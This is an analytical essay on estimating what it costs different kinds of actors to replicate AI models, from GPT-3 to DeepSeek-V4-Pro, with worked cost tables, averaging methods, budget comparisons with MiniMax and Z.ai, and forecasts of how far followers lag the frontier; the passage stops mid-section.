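The geometric mean is useful when there are several estimates of a single quantity and any of them could be wrong by a large factor. Cottier and colleagues had two estimates of what a fourth-generation TPU cost Google. They considered the manufacturing estimate of $2,203 too low because it left out research and development, and the estimate of $12,119, based on the price of a GPU with equivalent performance, too high because it included a seller's markup. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. An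 ordinary average would have been $7,200, or 38% more. The geometric mean was reasonable because both figures were estimates of the same cost. When actors pay different amounts, a total calculated from the geometric mean of their costs would be too low.

### Why average inputs give the wrong cost

A quick way to estimate the average cost is to put the average of each input into the equation. In the example population, average utilization is 42%, average K is 3.4, and the average price is 38.6% of the on-demand rate. With Cottier's $0.82 million for an ideal final run:

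> $0.82 million × 3.4 × 0.386 ÷ 0.42 = $2.56 million

The true average is $3.26 million, so this is 21% too low.

A small part of the error comes from averaging U, even though the equation divides by it. An actor at 25% utilization needs four times the ideal number of GPU-hours and an actor at 50% needs two times, so the average is three times. Dividing by their average utilization of 37.5% gives only 2.7 times. In the example population, averaging 1 ÷ U instead of U raises the estimate from $2.56 million to $2.65 million.

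This matters more when utilization varies widely. If U is lognormal, using its average understates the average cost by a factor of exp(σ²), which is 1.27 for a 90% interval of 10–50%. A normal distribution is worse because it always allows some values close to zero. The average of 1 ÷ U is then undefined, and a few extreme draws can dominate the result. Cottier and colleagues use a normal distribution for utilization but report medians and percentiles, which are much less sensitive to this problem than means. Anyone adapting their method to calculate a mean should set a minimum for U or switch to a lognormal.

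The rest of the gap, from $2.65 million to $3.26 million, exists because skill and cheap hardware go together in Cottier's examples. The lab has the best value of every input and the small team has the worst. Drawing K, U and price independently would create actors that don't exist in this population, such as a team with a lab's chips and a beginner's K. Their costs fall in the middle of the range, which pulls the average down and makes the spread too narrow.

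Cottier's wider input goes to the opposite extreme, since its low end combines the best value of all three factors and its high end the worst. That is right only if the factors are perfectly correlated. For three lognormal factors whose logarithms all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the combined σ is:

> σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ(σ₁σ₂ + σ₁σ₃ + σ₂σ₃)

Treating Cottier's range for each factor as a 90% interval gives:

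| Correlation (ρ) | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.9–4.6 million | $2.3 million |
| 0.5 | $0.6–6.4 million | $2.6 million |
| 1 | $0.5–8.2 million | $2.9 million |

The median is $2.0 million in every row. Correlation makes the tails longer, and the longer upper tail raises the mean.

The true correlation between inputs is probably positive but well below 1. Meta's experienced team seems to have paid close to the on-demand price for its chips, while the much smaller EleutherAI paid nothing. Drawing inputs by type of actor is the easiest way to include correlation, since it needs only a plausible set of values for each type. This leaves out correlation within a type, such as better-funded startups also having better engineers.

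### Epoch AI's simulation

The same issue arises when an estimator adds up the costs of several models. To compare final runs with research budgets at MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu ran a simulation with 50,000 draws. In each draw, they sampled a utilization, a price per GPU-hour and, for models whose developers published too little information, an amount of training compute. They then calculated the cost of every model.

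The price is lognormal, with a 10th percentile of $1.50 and a 90th of $3.00. Utilization has a 10th percentile of 15% and a 90th of 35%, both for pre-training and for fine-tuning on chosen examples. These are 80% intervals, so σ is the difference between the logs of the endpoints divided by 2.56. The 90% intervals are $1.36–3.31 for price and 13–39% for utilization. Together, price and utilization make the cost of a given amount of training uncertain by a factor of two either way.

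Within a draw, Denain and Wu use the same utilization and the same price for all models. Their reason is that both depend mainly on conditions in the market or the period, so if the true price was $3 for one model, it was probably high for the others too. This has a large effect on the total. Take ten models that each have a median cost of $1 million and the same known training compute:

| How the simulation draws price and utilization | 90% interval for the total |
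|---|---|
| Once for all ten models | $5–20 million |
| Separately for each model | $8.6–13.7 million |

With separate draws, high and low values mostly cancel out, and the total looks far more certain than it is. Adding more models would make the total look even more certain, although the estimator would have learned nothing about chip prices.

Shared draws are easier to justify for price than for utilization. Two models from one company in one year are likely to have run on similarly priced chips, but their utilization can differ. Even Nvidia's two Cosmos 3 models had utilizations of 23% and 30%. The real uncertainty about the total is probably between the values in the table's two rows, but closer to the first.

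An average over actors should treat prices as partly shared and partly specific to each actor. The market price of an H100 in a given month is the same for everyone, but a startup that signed a contract a year earlier may pay half as much. It is better to draw the market level once per pass and each actor's discount or premium separately. Utilization should be split the same way, because all actors face the limits of current hardware but differ in how well they deal with them.

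The utilization for reinforcement learning needs checking before anyone reuses the simulation, because the article's main text gives 5–20% but its appendix gives 1–10%. The midpoints of these ranges on a log scale are 10% and just over 3%, respectively, so the same training would cost about three times as much with the appendix's figures.

### Failed attempts and very expensive ones

Cottier's average assumes that the actor succeeds. This leaves out the money spent on failures, and it also changes who is in the average, since weaker actors fail more often. Suppose that in the example population the labs succeed 90% of the time, the startups 60% and the small teams 40%. Labs then make up 53% of the successes, though they make only 40% of the attempts. If failed projects cost as much as successful ones:

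| Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Average successful project | $2.5 million |
| Average attempt | $3.3 million |
| Spending by all actors per working model | $4.8 million |

The highest figure is almost twice the lowest, even though all three describe the same group of actors. If failed attempts end early, the cost per working model falls, as in the formula for repeated attempts.

The average also depends on what counts as a successful replication. OPT-175B did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on some tests, so someone with a strict standard might exclude it. That would leave only the wider range and raise the average from $2.4 million to $2.9 million.

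A few very expensive projects can also raise the mean a lot. Among the five runs with published figures for lost time, OPT-175B accounts for about two thirds of the total overrun, when each run's overrun is measured relative to an ideal run of the same model. Five runs are too few to establish the shape of the distribution, but a lognormal fitted to the other four would have given almost no probability to an overrun as large as OPT-175B's.

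One remedy is to add the disaster as a separate scenario. *Numerical Methods for Combining Considerations* does this for a forecast of when hospital numbers would peak in Britain's Omicron wave. The basic simulation gave 8–17 January 2022. The forecast widened to 7–19 January once it included a 15% chance of far more infections than expected, a 15% chance of much faster growth and a 10% chance of a drawn-out peak.

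For GPT-3, suppose that 3% of actors fail repeatedly and end up spending $40 million, while the rest follow the $0.5–8.1 million distribution. The median rises only from $2.0 million to $2.1 million, but the 95th percentile rises from $8.1 million to $11.3 million. The mean rises from $2.9 million to $4.0 million, an increase of almost 40% from a 3% risk that nobody has measured. When extreme cases affect the mean this much, it is more honest to report the median and the size of the disaster scenario alongside it.

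In practice, budgets cut off the upper tail of the cost distribution. A startup with $10 million can't complete a replication that costs $40 million, so it gives up. A simulation can handle this by giving each actor a budget and counting any draw above it as a failed attempt that cost the whole budget.

### Whether an average is useful

Cottier doubted that his average was very useful, because the important questions usually concern a particular kind of actor. For example, someone who wants to know how easily the top developer could produce the next leading model needs that developer's cost, and someone worried about relatively unskilled malicious groups needs the cost for amateurs. In the example population, the $3.3 million average is more than three times the lab's cost and well under half of the small team's, so it would mislead in both cases.

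The average also depends on weights that are hard to justify because most failed attempts go unreported. If labs made 20% of the attempts and small teams 40%, the average would rise from $3.3 million to $4.8 million even though each actor's costs stayed the same.

Forecasting total spending on replication still requires the population mean. An analyst who learns that an unidentified company has matched a frontier model also needs a population estimate, because they don't know which type's cost to use. The sensible estimate is a mixture weighted by how likely each type was to try and succeed. With the success rates above, there is a 53% chance that the company was a lab, 35% a startup and 12% a small team. The mean of that mixture is $2.5 million, but the analyst would do better to report the whole distribution, since the company could easily have spent $1 million or $8 million.

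Cottier's objection is therefore strongest against an average published alone. Computing the average already requires estimating the cost for each type of actor, so an estimator can publish those costs and their weights in one small table. Readers can then look only at the cost for amateurs, or recalculate the average with different weights if they expect more startups to attempt a replication next year.

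## A worked estimate for a 2026 model, and what drives the spread

DeepSeek-V4-Pro suits a worked example because DeepSeek has published its size, the amount of training data and most of its design. Training it took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training. The example assumes that every actor trains on H100s. In late November 2026, according to EconoTimes, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B200 for $9.52. The B200 is only a little more than twice as fast, so the H100 was cheaper per FLOP at equal utilization.

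### The final run

An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At 30% utilization and $2.35 per hour, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, an uninterrupted run takes:

> 9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸ × 0.3) ≈ 9.1 million GPU-hours
>
> 9.1 million × $2.35 ≈ $21 million

Two earlier runs allow a check on the GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about a third of V4-Pro's compute. Its pre-training used 2.66 million GPU-hours, which scales up to 7.9 million for V4-Pro. Llama 3.1 405B took about four times V4-Pro's compute. Willison notes that it used 30.84 million GPU-hours, which also scales down to 7.9 million.

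Both developers' chips therefore ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, slightly above the example's 30%. But Llama isn't a mixture-of-experts model, and V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as V3 to divide among the chips. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for Chinese developers using H800s, so V4-Pro would take 7.8–18 million GPU-hours. A figure of 30% is therefore reasonable for a good team but optimistic for an average one.

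DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, for which Denain and Wu use a higher peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. V3 reached only 23% of that peak, so the 35% already includes whatever DeepSeek gained from using 8-bit numbers. Combining the 8-bit peak with 30% utilization would cut the cost of V4-Pro's run to $14 million, but that assumes higher utilization than V3 achieved.

### Three actors

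The next table adds waste and experiments for three actors. The inputs are round numbers for illustration.

| | Leading lab | Funded startup | First-time team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours at full peak speed | 2.72 million | 2.72 million | 2.72 million |
| Utilization (U) | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| GPU-hours without interruptions | 6.8 million | 9.1 million | 13.6 million |
| Waste factor (W) | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
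| GPU-hours with waste | 7.2 million | 10.9 million | 21.8 million |
| Price per GPU-hour (P) | $1.50 | $2.35 | $4.00 |
| Cost of the final run | $10.7 million | $25.6 million | $87.2 million |
| Experiment multiplier (K) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Project cost | $21 million | $102 million | $697 million |
| H100s needed to finish the final run in 90 days | 3,300 | 5,000 | 10,100 |

The first-time team pays eight times as much as the lab for the final run and 32 times as much for the whole project. It also needs three times as many connected chips to finish in the same time, and it is the actor least likely to obtain them.

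### Which average, and over whom

With equal weights, the mean cost is $274 million, the median is $102 million and the geometric mean is $115 million. The first-time team accounts for 85% of the three actors' combined cost and the lab for 3%, so the mean depends mostly on the least certain inputs in the table.

The weights matter about as much as the choice of average:

| Share of attempts by labs, startups and first-time teams | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
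|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $274 million | $102 million | $115 million |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $113 million | $21 million | $49 million |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | $189 million | $102 million | $80 million |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $451 million | $697 million | $277 million |

The median jumps from one actor's cost to another's because the example gives every actor of the same type the same cost. A simulation with a range of costs for each type would smooth out these jumps.

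Equal weights are hard to defend as a forecast because very few teams without experience could raise $697 million, and those that could would probably hire experienced people first. The second row of the table seems more realistic, and even there first-time teams make up 10% of attempts but 62% of spending.

### What drives the 32-fold spread

As with GPT-3, taking logarithms shows how much each input contributes to the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive actor:

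| | Ratio between first-time team and lab | Logarithm | Share of the spread | Share without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment multiplier (K) | 4.0 | 0.60 | 40% | – |
| Price (P) | 2.7 | 0.43 | 28% | 47% |
| Utilization (U) | 2.0 | 0.30 | 20% | 33% |
| Waste factor (W) | 1.5 | 0.18 | 12% | 20% |
| Total | 32 | 1.51 | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-3, the hardware price accounted for the largest share of the spread, 43%, followed by utilization and waste. Cottier's range covered only the final run, so experiments couldn't contribute to it. If experiments are left out of the 2026 estimate too, price, utilization and waste rank in the same order, with similar shares. The different ranking in the full 2026 estimate therefore doesn't show that price has become less important since 2022.

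A team's skill affects three of the four inputs, so their shares of the spread don't represent separate causes. If the first-time team hired people as good as the lab's and still paid $4 per GPU-hour, its cost would fall from $697 million to $57 million. If it got the lab's price but kept its own staff, its cost would fall only to $262 million. When the three inputs are grouped together, skill accounts for 72% of the spread and access to cheap hardware for 28%. These two causes also overlap, since money helps a team get both.

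An input's contribution in dollars also depends on what the team has already improved. Cutting K from 8 to 2 saves the first-time team $523 million if it does nothing else, but only $64 million if it has already matched the lab on everything else. The logarithmic shares are the same in either order, but they don't show how much money an improvement would save.

The inputs are also strongly correlated. Only 29% of the variance in the logarithm of the cost comes from the inputs varying separately, and the other 71% comes from bad values occurring together. If an estimator drew each input independently, the combination that costs $697 million would come up once in 81 draws instead of once in three, and the mean would fall from $274 million to $154 million.

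### Varying one input at a time

A sensitivity test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The table does this for the funded startup, whose cost is $102 million. It first tries the values of the other two actors, then a range that is plausible for the startup itself:

| Input | Range across the three actors | Startup's cost | Plausible range for the startup | Startup's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
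| K | 2–8 | $51–205 million | 3–6 | $77–154 million |
| P | $1.50–4.00 | $65–174 million | $2.10–3.53 | $92–154 million |
| U | 40–20% | $77–154 million | 35–15% | $88–205 million |
| W | 1.05–1.6 | $90–137 million | 1.2–1.6 | $102–137 million |

The plausible range for K is the one suggested earlier for a new team with a detailed published recipe. The range for P runs from the low end of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year contracts in April 2026 to the median on-demand rate that EconoTimes gave for mid-October. The range for U is the one Denain and Wu use.

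Experiments account for more of the spread between actors than anything else, but utilization is the largest source of uncertainty in this startup's cost. Someone estimating that cost would therefore learn most from the startup's utilization on an earlier run, or on a short test with the chips it plans to rent.

That result depends on the assumption that lower utilization in the final run makes the experiments more expensive too, which the cost equation builds in by multiplying the final run's cost by K. If the experiments instead cost a fixed $77 million, the total would range only from $99 million to $128 million across the 15–35% utilization range. The real effect of utilization is probably somewhere in between, since experiments and the final run usually share software. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently anyway, because teams lose time to debugging,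 failed jobs and waiting between runs.

Training compute is the same for all three actors, so it isn't in the table, but it can still change the cost a lot. If a year of progress in methods cut Q to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and K stayed the same, the startup would pay $38 million instead of $102 million. The lab and the first-time team would save the same percentage, so the spread would still be 32-fold.

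### Fitting the inputs to the evidence

Some of the round inputs don't match the evidence well. The lab's 40% utilization is higher than DeepSeek achieved with V3, and Reflection AI, a well-funded startup, got only 21% on its mixture-of-experts model. Waste factors of 1.05 and 1.2 are low for a design that gave DeepSeek serious trouble with loss spikes. The startup's $2.35 was out of date by October, when completed rentals averaged $2.74. On the other hand, the first-time team's $4 is above the median advertised price of $3.53, and a K of 8 is above the suggested range of 3–6 for a new team with a published recipe.

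The following inputs seem more realistic for late 2026:

| | Leading lab | Funded startup | First-time team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (U) | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Waste factor (W) | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Price per GPU-hour (P) | $1.50 | $2.74 | $3.53 |
| Experiment multiplier (K) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cost of the final run | $13 million | $42 million | $115 million |
| Project cost | $27 million | $167 million | $692 million |

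The startup's cost rises by more than 60%. The first-time team's cost barely changes because the lower price and smaller K happen to offset worse utilization and more waste. The equal-weight mean rises to $295 million, the median to $167 million and the geometric mean to $146 million.

The spread shrinks from 32-fold to 26-fold, and the factors contribute to it more evenly. Experiments now account for 34%, price and utilization for 26% each, and waste for 14%. If the first-time team's K were 4, which is also within the suggested range, experiments would drop to 24%, behind price and utilization at 30% each. So whether experiments contribute most depends heavily on how much a new team can learn from DeepSeek's report. Since that report gives the design in detail but not the training data, a fairly high K still seems more likely.

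The lab's hourly chip price is the least certain input in its column. The project comes to $16 million if the lab's own chips are valued by depreciation, at about $0.90 per hour, and $42 million if they are valued at the market rent of $2.35.

### Comparing the result with real budgets

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are the best available comparison for the funded startup, because both train large models and publish their accounts. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports $297 million for the first half of 2026, up from $124 million in the first half of 2025, and attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training.

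Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, spent 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives 2.13 billion yuan, or about $317 million, for the first half of 2026. Combining the annual and half-year figures gives each company's spending for the twelve months to June 2026:

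| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development, July 2025 to June 2026 | $426 million | About $540 million |
| Startup's cost with round inputs ($102 million), as a share | 24% | 19% |
| Startup's cost with adjusted inputs ($167 million), as a share | 39% | 31% |
| First-time team's cost ($697 million), as a share | 164% | 129% |

These budgets include staff, so they overstate what was available for computing. MiniMax paid its employees a total of $69 million in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them worked on research, $228 million of the research budget for that half went to other things, probably mostly computing. A company like this could therefore cover either startup estimate from a year's budget and have money left for other models.

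At $697 million, the first-time team would have to spend more on one replication than either experienced company spent on all its research in a year. Inexperience could be that expensive, but a team with that much money would have strong reasons to hire experts, copy more of the recipe or stop early, so few projects would reach the full amount.

Z.ai's own GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, allows a more direct comparison. It has 18 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so its training compute by the six-FLOP rule was about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of V4-Pro's total. With the startup's round inputs, the project would cost $34 million, or 11% of Z.ai's research spending in the first half of the year. With the first-time team's inputs, it would cost $233 million, or 73%. The higher figure is hard to believe because Z.ai was also developing several other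 models in that period, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Budgets can only rule out estimates that are too high. Z.ai's accounts, for example, would look the same if GLM-5.3-Flash had cost $15 million. Budgets are an even weaker check on the $21 million estimate for the leading lab, because Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research computing at $4.1 billion, about 190 times as much.

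### A model at the very frontier

*DeepSeek-V4* puts the Pro model's reasoning about three to six months behind the leading models of the time. Replicating one of those leading models would cost more because the run is larger and the recipe is secret. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply 86–400 million GPU-hours, or 10 to 44 times the 9.1 million estimated for V4-Pro.

If the target needs ten times V4-Pro's compute, the final run costs the lab $107 million and the startup $256 million with the round inputs. If the secret recipe raises K to 4 for the lab and 6 for the startup, their projects cost about $430 million and $1.5 billion.

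These totals assume that experiments become ten times as expensive along with the final run, which is probably too pessimistic for a given recipe. But Denain and Wu argue that frontier companies have many plausible research directions and must test them at scale to find out which work.

Getting enough chips also becomes harder than paying for them. The startup would need about 50,000 H100s to finish such a run in 90 days, and leading labs dominate the market for clusters of that size. EconoTimes reported in November that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

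For the first-time team, the cost equation gives a figure in the billions, but this has little practical meaning because such a team almost certainly can't replicate a frontier model in the near future. If only leading labs can make a serious attempt, costs will vary much less across actual attempts than in the V4-Pro example, even though the average cost is higher.

### What the estimate omits

Post-training is the largest gap in the compute estimate, since the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers only pre-training. Z.ai's experience suggests that a replicator can't skip it. GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in a month of additional post-training, yet it completed over 50% more coding tasks in the company's own test.

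Reinforcement learning is also expensive per FLOP because generating answers uses the chips inefficiently. If it adds 10% to the startup's training compute and runs at 10% utilization instead of 30%, it adds $6 million, or 30%, to the cost of an uninterrupted final run. At 3% utilization, close to the midpoint of the range in Denain and Wu's appendix, it adds about $20 million and nearly doubles the cost.

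Including staff costs would narrow the spread from 32-fold to 13-fold, because they add proportionally more to the lab's bill than to the first-time team's. MiniMax had 568 full-time employees in June 2026, and its pay for the half-year, including shares, was equivalent to about $243,000 per employee per year. At that rate, a team of 100 working for a year costs $24 million. At the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues give for research staff at leading developers, the lab's team of 100 would cost $33 million, which is more than its computing. With staff included, the lab would pay about $54 million, the startup $127 million and the first-time team $722 million.

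The example also assumes that every final run succeeds. If the first-time team has a 40% chance of success per attempt and failures stop halfway, its expected spending on final runs rises by 75%. But it doesn't have to repeat all its experiments, so the project's expected cost rises only from $697 million to $763 million. If the startup has a 60% chance per attempt, its expected cost rises from $102 million to $111 million. These increases would be larger if a failed run exposed a problem that required new experiments.

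The estimate also leaves out data and capital. The startup, for example, may have to rent its 5,000 H100s for a full year, which would cost $103 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour, almost exactly its estimated project cost. But the final run would use them for only 90 days, so the experiments would have to fit into the remaining nine months.

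## Forecasting who can afford to replicate

An actor replicates a model only if it wants to and its budget exceeds its own cost. The expected number of replicators is therefore a sum over all actors:

> expected replicators = sum of P(wants to try) × P(budget > own cost, if it wants to try)

The second probability is conditional because actors that want a model more also tend to budget more for it. If an actor's cost is lognormal, this probability is the share of a standard normal distribution below ln(budget ÷ median cost) ÷ σ.

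The example below uses the adjusted costs for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as medians. It assumes a 90% interval for each actor's cost from one third of the median to three times the median, which makes σ about 0.67. The numbers of actors, their budgets and their interest are invented.

| | Leading labs | Funded startups | First-time teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Share that want to try | 50% | 40% | 20% |
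| Budget | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Median cost | $27 million | $167 million | $692 million |
| Chance that the budget is enough | Over 99% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Expected replicators | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

The forecast total is 9.5 actors. The average cost for the 65 actors that want to try is $479 million, which is more than any of them has, so a forecast based on the average would give zero. Using the lab's $27 million for everyone would give 65. Using a separate median for each type of actor would count only the five labs and miss the startups that are efficient or lucky enough to succeed on $100 million.

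The 22% for startups could reflect real differences between them, or the estimator's uncertainty about what they pay if they are all alike. In the first case, usually between two and seven of the 20 interested startups can afford the project. In the second, there is a 22% chance that all 20 can afford it and a 78% chance that none can. The expected number is 4.4 in both cases, but the second forecast is far less certain.

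The sum counts actors that can pay. To forecast the number of working models, the estimator also has to multiply each term by the chance that the actor gets enough chips and its run succeeds.

If every cost in the example were a third as high, the expected number would rise from 9.5 to about 25, or 2.7 times as many. In 2022, Cottier expected a much larger increase from a similar fall in cost.

### The 2022 forecast for GPT-3

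Cottier estimated that roughly ten actors had developed GPT-3-like models between May 2020 and August 2022. Better balancing model size and data later seemed to cut the cost of training such a model to a third. He reasoned that small budgets are far more common than large ones, so about ten times as many actors could afford it, which gave 100 more actors by August 2024. He then cut that number to 20 to account for the shortage of talent. Both steps were rough guesses, and he had spent less time on this cost estimate than on his others.

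A threefold saving gives ten times as many actors only if the distribution of budgets is very steep, with the number of actors that have at least a given budget proportional to that budget to the power of −2.1. With a power of −1, the same saving would have given 30 more actors instead of 100. The saving was also probably smaller, and with the factor of 1.6 from the corrected scaling law, Cottier's steep distribution gives only about 27.

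He defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense language model (one that isn't a mixture of experts) trained with at least 10²³ FLOP and roughly enough data for its size. Epoch AI lists about 37 models of all kinds above 10²³ FLOP by the end of August 2022 and 273 by the end of August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), 198 of the 221 such models known by October 2024 were language models. At that rate, about 210 of the 236 models added between the two August dates were language models.

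These figures count models, but Cottier forecast the number of actors. If he was right about 20 new actors, they and the original ten made an average of seven language models each in two years. If there were 100 new actors, the average was just under two.

For comparison, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. Judging by their names, they came from about 12 developers, or 2.75 models each. At that ratio, there would be about 67 new actors at the lower threshold. This is probably too high, because developers often release smaller models in families. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models above 10²³ FLOP by April 2024.

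At least 11 developers missing from Cottier's survey had reached the threshold by August 2024: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Baichuan, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and xAI. These names come mostly from lists of the largest models, so there were certainly others. The number of new actors seems most likely to be between 30 and 60, which is more than Cottier's final forecast but well below his first.

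The number of teams that could have matched GPT-3 was probably even higher. Cottier calculated that matching it in 2022 took only 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, barely above the threshold. After two more years of better training methods, a team could have matched GPT-3 with less compute than the threshold and so been left out of the count.

Anyone who checked the forecast in 2024 would also have found fewer models than someone who checked it later. By April of that year, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and listed 86 more as possible. Epoch AI's later data show about 200 by the same date.

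### Which assumption failed

Cottier's forecast accounted for the falling cost of training but kept budgets and interest fixed, which seems to have been its main mistake. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the period he surveyed, and many companies suddenly had a reason to train a language model.

The timing supports this explanation. Epoch AI lists about 8 Chinese models above the threshold by mid-2023 and about 50 by the start of 2024. Chip prices and the supply of experienced engineers probably did not improve that much in six months. Cottier had listed willingness to pay as a priority for further research.

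His allowance for talent may also have been too pessimistic, since it removed 80 of the 100 expected actors. But higher budgets can buy talent, so we can't use the count to separate the two errors.

He predicted more accurately what kind of actor would succeed. In 2022, he was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a well-funded AI company or a collaboration with one. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues had confirmed by April 2024, companies alone had developed 71, and collaborations between companies and universities had developed another six. Universities alone had developed two, and government institutions two. So the number of actors grew mostly because more companies developed these models.

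### Frontier costs rise while the cost of a fixed ability falls

Matching GPT-3 keeps getting cheaper, but matching the latest model keeps getting more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models, counting depreciation and electricity, grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0–2.9). The factor was 3.0 when they excluded models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs are less certain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a range of 2 to 3.5.

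The upper part of that range fits recent years better. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, costs grow by a factor of about 3.6 per year. Epoch AI also gives depreciation-based costs of $2 million for GPT-3, $40 million for GPT-4 and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the cost tripled every year.

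Starting from GPT-4's cost, Cottier and colleagues projected that a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Applying the same growth rate to Grok 4's cost gives $1.8 billion for that date.

In Karpathy's case, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of 2.5 per year. Combining Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress with the fall in hardware prices gives a factor of about 3.7 per year.

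Efficiency gains help leaders as well as followers. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an access effect, in which more actors can train a model to a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which each actor can get a better model for the same money. Because the leaders invest most, they tend to reach new abilities first, even while older abilities spread. The number of actors able to match GPT-3 can therefore grow quickly without any of them catching up with the frontier.

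The two trends can be combined to estimate how far behind a follower will be. Suppose that frontier costs grow by a factor g per year and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor d per year. A frontier model from a year ago is then g × d times cheaper to match than today's, because it cost g times less originally and has become d times cheaper since. If today's frontier model costs C and a follower can spend B, its lag in years is:

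> lag = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g × d)

| Follower's budget as a share of the frontier cost | Lag with slow trends (g = 2.4, d = 2.5) | Lag with fast trends (g = 3.5, d = 3.7) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 months | 5 months |
| One tenth | 15 months | 11 months |
| One hundredth | 31 months | 22 months |
| One thousandth | 46 months | 32 months |

A tenfold difference in money therefore means a delay of only about a year. Faster growth at the frontier also shortens the delay for a given budget share, because older targets were much cheaper, but it makes that share harder to maintain. Under either set of trends, a follower with a fixed budget falls about six months further behind every year.

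The table assumes that the follower is as efficient as the leader. A first-time team that pays 26 times as much as a leading lab for the same model, as in the adjusted V4-Pro estimate, would wait as long as a team that is as efficient as the leader but has a budget 26 times smaller, which adds 15 to 22 months to the wait.

### How close followers were in 2026

*DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek rated V4 slightly below the best models from Google and OpenAI at the time and put its lag at about three to six months. The comparison was already slightly out of date when DeepSeek released the model in April, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the same week and Anthropic was testing its Mythos model with a small group of companies.

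Even so, V4 was much closer to the frontier than expected from its cost. At market rents, V4-Pro's final run would cost a good team about $21 million, roughly 1/24 of the estimate for Grok 4. For that ratio, the lag formula predicts a lag of 15 to 21 months. The apparent lag may be shorter partly because of a better recipe and partly because DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models, which US officials allege and China denies. DeepSeek's choice of tests may also make the lag look shorter than it is.

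Tests of another Chinese model suggest that the lag depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise British and American government tests of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, K3 never gained full control over what the program would run, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would see a smaller gap.

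Money doesn't fully determine the lag either. After GPT-3 appeared, DeepMind had a better model within seven months, and the startup AI21 Labs had a similar one after about a year. Google took around 18 months, although it could easily have afforded the run. Cottier thought Google had been less interested in scaling up language models. The affordability sum would represent this as a low probability of wanting to try, even for an actor with more than enough money.

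Followers in 2026 want to replicate frontier training runs, but their budgets are much smaller than the leaders'. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about ten times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research and development in the year to June, though Anthropic's figure also covers running its models for customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

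It is harder to judge what DeepSeek can afford because it doesn't publish its accounts. Gordon cites press reports that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of $20 billion, mainly to offer its researchers enough to stay.

The gap in spending may be widening. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year, while MiniMax's research budget for the first half of 2026 was 2.4 times that of a year earlier. If budgets for single training runs diverged at the same rate, the formula implies that MiniMax would fall two to three months further behind each year.

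### A lasting barrier or a short delay

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that only a handful of states will be able to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, because the cost multiplies every year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They think smaller states can control how they run and use AI models, but can't build the best ones. The fixed-budget case supports their argument, since a government that spends the same sum each year will fall steadily further behind even though its own models keep improving.

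Epoch AI's counts support the view that cost only causes a short delay:

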